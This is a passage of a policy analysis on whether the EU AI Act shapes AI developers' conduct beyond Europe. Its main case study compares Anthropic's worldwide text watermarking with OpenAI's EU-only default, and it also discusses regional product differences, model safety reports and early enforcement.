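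Outside Europe, few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA found three exceptions, Peru, Canada and Brazil, but even these are weak examples. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's and seventeen more bills, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada's bill had spent years in Parliament, and industry pressure had already softened parts of Brazil's.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency, but its requirements and penalties are much weaker. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, while fines under the EU AI Act go up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. Switzerland chose targeted changes to existing laws. Norway is incorporating the EU AI Act, but it belongs to the EU's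 single market, so this is poor evidence that other governments find the Act persuasive.

CEPA's explanations include that the Act is complicated enough that EU lawyers struggle with it, that it puts heavy costs on companies before they can sell anything, and that the EU moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach. CEPA's count may be out of date, because it was writing while Brazil's bill was still before the lower house and the EU was still working out the Act's details. It also thought that a serious AI accident could send governments looking for a ready-made law.

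Almost all of this concerns the Act's rules for AI applications, such as software used in hiring or medicine. The Act regulates the most capable models separately, and CEPA names no country that has copied those duties. The most similar laws are the American state laws, which may have copied from the EU, though this is doubtful. The states took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, not from the EU, and none of them adopted the EU's category of manipulation.

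CSIS thinks the American and European rules developed together, because many of the same people worked on both. Bengio supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began helping to write the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of one of the Code's working groups and helped write the report that Newsom commissioned. The same few companies lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic, and many of the same advocacy groups took part. The lead writer of the CSIS report, Laura Caroli, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious motive to play down Europe's influence.

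## Have developers changed what they do beyond the place that made the rule?

At least one developer has, though on labelling, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Since August 2026, Anthropic has put an invisible watermark in the text its new Claude models write for users in every country, to comply with an EU rule. OpenAI faced the same rule and turned its watermark on by default only in the EU. The two companies sell similar products and announced their plans within two months of each other, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether developers apply EU requirements outside the EU.

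### One rule, two watermarks

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking, separate from the one for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations signed it but only 82 signed the section on marking, according to GeekWire. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 82, and so is Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models.

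Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good words to choose from. Normally a random number settles the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers notice nothing, while anyone with the key can check whether the words follow the resulting pattern.

In a simplified version, the model has two equally good words at each free choice, and a key determines which one it uses. Marked text always matches the key, while other text matches about half the time. Over 20 free choices, unmarked text has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching every time (1 in 2²⁰). Over three choices, the chance is one in eight, so a short passage proves very little.

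According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company applies the mark at the model level, so it appears in Anthropic's own apps, in the API that other companies use to build products on Claude, and when Amazon, Google or Microsoft supply the model through their cloud services. OpenAI's rollout is much narrower, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

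| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| On by default | Supported models, worldwide | Eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, in the EU |
| Companies using the API | Marked worldwide | Off, but customers anywhere can turn it on for some models |
| Reason for the scope | No lasting way yet to limit it by region | Room to learn from real use and feedback |
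| Who can check a text | Organisations that EU law makes eligible, and some businesses with duties of their own | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's choice comes close to showing a real de facto effect. The company started marking text when Europe began to require it, names the EU law as its reason, and marks text for Americans too. United Nations University stresses that the law did not require Anthropic to do this worldwide. Google would be a weaker example even if it marked everything, because its watermark predates the requirement. By 2024, Google's researchers had already tried their watermarking technique, which Anthropic adapted, on part of the traffic to Google's Gemini model.

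### Why didn't Anthropic stop at Europe?

Anthropic says it is marking text globally "at launch" because it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and that it is still evaluating other approaches. Because the reason it gives is an engineering limit, the company remains free to stop marking text outside the region that made the rule later.

In early November, the Hungarian outlet Qubit's *Az Anthropic a régebbi modelljeire is kiterjeszti a digitális vízjel funkciót* (2026) reported that Anthropic was extending its digital watermark to older models such as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, again worldwide and with no way to switch it off. Anthropic added the watermark to another group of models two weeks later, according to *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) in New University, the student newspaper of the University of California, Irvine. On those models, the watermark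 appears only if developers leave the settings that control the model's random choices at their defaults, so some technically minded customers can avoid it wherever they are.

*The EU AI Act* (2026), a September briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, cites Anthropic as perhaps the most significant case of a provider changing its behaviour globally because of the Act. The firm adds that the decision may have been more about computing power, since serving a different model in each region takes a lot of it.

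A shared system can need less computing capacity than separate ones because it can use the same machines for customers who are busy at different hours. Suppose European demand peaks at 100 units of computing while American demand is at 40, and American demand peaks at 100 while European demand is at 40. Two separate systems would need 200 units in all, 43 percent more than the 140 that one shared system needs.

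That can't be the whole explanation, though. As Anthropic describes it, the watermark changes how the software picks among words and doesn't change the model itself. In principle, the same machines could watermark the response to a request from Lyon but not one from Ohio. OpenAI does have a regional default, although it may be paying for separate capacity to provide it.

The Act's reach may also help explain why Anthropic marks everything. The Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their system's output inside it, and a paragraph that Claude writes for someone in Ohio can be on a French website within the hour. The Commission's guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU shouldn't trigger the duties by itself. But the law firm Slaughter and May thinks it unclear how a provider would prove that a use was any of those things, and other guidance suggests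 that a ban in the terms of service may not be enough. A provider that marks everything doesn't have to prove it. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason, so this is a guess, but it would fit the word "durable", because a filter that relied on a user's location would miss text that crosses a border afterwards.

If the guess is right, the worldwide watermark is partly an effect of EU law applying abroad, which Greenleaf distinguishes from voluntary adoption. The distinction matters for forecasting because a company that marks American text to avoid legal risk in Europe would stop once the Commission wrote a clear exemption, while one that does so out of conviction would continue.

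American law is a less likely cause. CREATe, a copyright research centre, points out that a "very similar" Californian act took effect on the same day and may also have contributed. But Anthropic names only the EU's law, and OpenAI, which is also subject to Californian law, leaves text unmarked by default in America. California probably doesn't require a watermark in text, because otherwise OpenAI would be taking a legal risk that nobody seems to have noticed.

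Anthropic also had a commercial reason to mark text in the model's output. Article 50 puts the duty on whoever provides the finished AI system, which for many products is a company that has built on Claude. Marking Claude's output helps all of those companies comply. Anthropic signed the marking code as a provider of both models and systems. OpenAI lets its API customers decide whether to mark text.

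Popularity clearly didn't motivate Anthropic. Slaughter and May report that the announcement drew anger online, mostly from people who feared that the watermark would alter the output or that lightly edited human writing would carry an AI label. Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022 that duties spread more easily when customers value them. This duty spread even though customers disliked it, so Anthropic must have thought that limiting it would be quite difficult.

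Americans' text carries the watermark too, but Americans have less access to the detector than Europeans do. Anthropic restricts it to the kinds of organisation that EU law makes eligible, such as regulators, the media, independent researchers and schools, and civil society groups qualify only if they are in the EU. Simon Cole, a professor who studies forensic science, told New University that it could be a problem if people accused based on a watermark could not test the detector themselves.

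### Why did OpenAI stop at the border?

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* presented the company's practices on safety, transparency and provenance as in line with the EU framework. About nine weeks later, OpenAI limited one of those practices, text watermarking, to the EU. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls this a "phased approach" and says that text watermarking is still an early technology with significant limitations.

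The company's own tests support this. The detector caught about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) and about 95 percent of marked 400-token passages when set to flag one unmarked passage in a hundred by mistake. In a separate test on the longer passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 percent to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent. A student could make such changes in a few minutes to hide the use of ChatGPT. A company may reasonably hesitate to apply a mark worldwide when it is this easy to remove.

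Developers also have a commercial reason not to extend watermarking to places that don't require it. OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, after a survey in which almost 30 percent of users said they would use the service less if it did. This was the company's own survey, and what people say they will do is usually a poor guide to their behaviour. Even so, if those users each cut their use by only a tenth, total use would fall by about 3 percent, which is a lot to give up in countries where no law requires watermarking. OpenAI also controls all of ChatGPT, so it can turn a feature on for one region relatively easily.

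In terms of the earlier cost example, OpenAI probably faced a high cost of obeying the rule elsewhere and a low cost of keeping a second version. Anthropic seems to have faced the reverse, or thought it did. So whether a duty is divisible depends on the company as well as the duty, particularly on how the company sells its models and who its customers are. That makes the theory harder to use, because someone who had read only Article 50 could not have predicted which of the two would apply the rule worldwide.

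In a Vienna master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) found "neither uniform adoption nor systematic resistance" among American firms. She predicted that general-purpose AI delivered over the internet would follow EU rules worldwide, because one central system serves everybody, while AI built into hardware would vary by region. Her account of the law stops at 1 June 2026, before either Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark. Anthropic's watermark fits her prediction for online AI, but OpenAI's doesn't, even though ChatGPT is clearly an online general-purpose service.

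Her evidence never fully supported her conclusion. She infers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make design choices to EU standards and apply them globally, mainly because they signed the EU's code for general-purpose models. Signing shows that a company has engaged with the rules, but not what it does for a customer in Texas. She also thinks the EU's privacy law was easy to apply worldwide because companies could add compliance around an unchanged product. Frankenreiter's findings suggest the opposite lesson, since companies can also add that compliance for Europeans alone.

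The more original part of the thesis is about how Americans are affected when a company applies the EU's rules worldwide. Gmeiner argues that several of the AI Act's duties would raise serious First Amendment problems if Congress enacted them, because American law tightly limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A private company that follows the EU's rules in the United States raises no such problem, since the Constitution restrains governments and no American government ordered the company to comply. On this view, Claude's American users now have a labelling rule that Congress might struggle to impose. She thinks the resulting pressure will fall on Congress, but there isn't much yet because only one of the two companies marks American text.

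### What does Europe get late, or not at all?

A duty that is hard to confine to one region doesn't always spread to others. An AI company that can't cheaply make a European version of a feature can keep that feature out of Europe while still selling its other products there. Slaughter and May expect some providers to delay or withhold features, or possibly whole products, for that reason.

In most examples, it is hard to establish which law was responsible. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, so it can apply extra safeguards. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the EU would get this some weeks later, "to account for regional requirements". OpenAI evidently had some European rule in mind, but it didn't name one in that report. Guessing a person's age from their behaviour raises questions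 under privacy law, so the AI Act isn't the most likely reason for the delay. The delay also made European users wait longer for a safeguard, so it isn't an example of stricter protection for them.

Gmeiner cites Meta's smart glasses as a product that a company withheld from Europe. She attributes the absence of their AI features to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which a company would have to design into a device from the start and couldn't add after selling it. This is a coherent explanation of why hardware might differ, but a shaky one for this decision. The high-risk duties weren't in force when the press article she relies on appeared in March 2026, and the EU has since postponed some of them to December 2027. The article's headline gives EU regulations in general as the reason. A wearable camera also raises privacy issues unrelated to the AI Act.

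Neither case is good evidence about the frontier rules. Both show that companies vary AI products by region when they want to, so not every regional difference is a response to the AI Act. Companies also varied their products by region under earlier EU laws. According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs how platforms moderate content, led some American firms to redesign only the services they offer in Europe.

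### Does citing the Act count?

In the same article, the contributor is more hopeful about AI, citing a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of what almost 3,000 companies worldwide disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of the companies that cite the EU AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. The contributor takes this as a sign that the Act is already having a global effect.

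The figure is hard to interpret because the article does not give the number of companies that cite the Act or the make-up of the sample. It could be accurate even if the Act mostly interests European companies. Suppose 900 of the companies are in the EU and 2,100 are elsewhere, and that 300 cite the Act, 144 of them from outside the EU. Then 48 percent of the companies citing it are from outside the EU, which matches "nearly half", but 17 percent of the EU companies cite it and only 7 percent of the others do.

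Foreign companies may also mention the Act simply because it applies to them. An American bank that uses AI to assess borrowers in Germany has to comply, but its disclosure doesn't show how it treats borrowers in Ohio. Almost none of the 3,000 can be frontier developers, since there are only a handful. The contributor concedes part of this, writing that the real test is whether people affected by AI can understand and challenge its use, not whether companies mention the law in their policies.

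### What can model reports show?

The watermark is visible in a product, but most of the conduct that the frontier rules cover happens inside the company. The reports that developers publish with new models come closest to showing it. If a developer published the results of a test that only the EU asks for, on a model it also sells in America, that would be good evidence of an effect beyond Europe. A manipulation test is the one to look for, because the state laws leave manipulation out.

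Two reports from 2026 were published one before and one after the companies' documents changed. In February, OpenAI assessed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex under the Preparedness Framework, which had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk ten months earlier. Nothing in that policy would have prompted a test for manipulation, even though OpenAI had signed the Code by then. Anthropic's later report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said the company had tested for risks in the areas outlined in its compliance framework and its voluntary policy. The compliance framework had probably listed manipulation since March. If so, Anthropic applied the EU's extra category when testing models that it also sells in America. But Anthropic's statement about which areas it tested doesn't give outsiders a result they could check.

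The text of a public report is the same everywhere, but OpenAI promises updates only for models subject to the AI Act.

The biggest changes in safety practice this year owed little to any rule. No regulator had ordered OpenAI's training pause or Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, and both applied everywhere. Anyone who compared the companies' conduct in December 2025 and September 2026 would find that it had become much stricter across jurisdictions, and could easily credit the laws with the change.

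### What has enforcement changed so far?

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is still the most detailed accusation that a developer broke SB 53. The group said that OpenAI should have had safeguards against misalignment in place before deploying the model. OpenAI uses the model internally and sells it everywhere, so a penalty would have had effects well beyond California. A state that enforced a promise to have such safeguards would raise the standard for all of the model's users, without any company having to extend the rule voluntarily.

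It is unknown whether the complaint influenced the looser wording of OpenAI's May framework, and any effect on the company's conduct is even harder to find.

The European Commission's position was weak until its enforcement powers began in August. According to press reports that Gmeiner cites, it sought a meeting with Anthropic about Mythos in the spring, and Anthropic was unable to attend. Gmeiner asks whether Mythos might count as a high-risk system, but the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models fit it better. Those duties may not have applied in full while Anthropic was sharing the model mainly with selected American companies.

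A month after the Commission's powers began, Slaughter and May thought it was still unclear whether the Commission would refrain from acting against a company that followed the Code, since the Code states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Responsibility is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the larger providers with some untested exceptions, and the member states, many of which have several authorities of their own.

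A lack of fines at this stage is only weak evidence that developers are complying. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some developer has already broken one of the rules, and a 5 percent chance that a breach would have led to a public penalty by now. Seeing no penalty should then lower the first figure only to about 49 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the true figure is probably low too, because regulators are slow and these powers are new. Vague frameworks reduce it further, because they leave less to breach.

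The rules can change what developers do even without fines. Anthropic changed every new model it sells before anyone had paid a fine under Article 50, and it is now changing its older models to meet a deadline. Developers seem to respond to a specific duty with a deadline, even when they disagree about how far to extend the duty.

That deadline will also make the companies' conduct unusually easy to check. From 2 December, researchers with access to both companies' detectors could ask ChatGPT and Claude for the same long essay from Lyon and from Toronto, and check each essay for a mark. If both companies are doing what they have announced, every essay except ChatGPT's in Toronto will have one.
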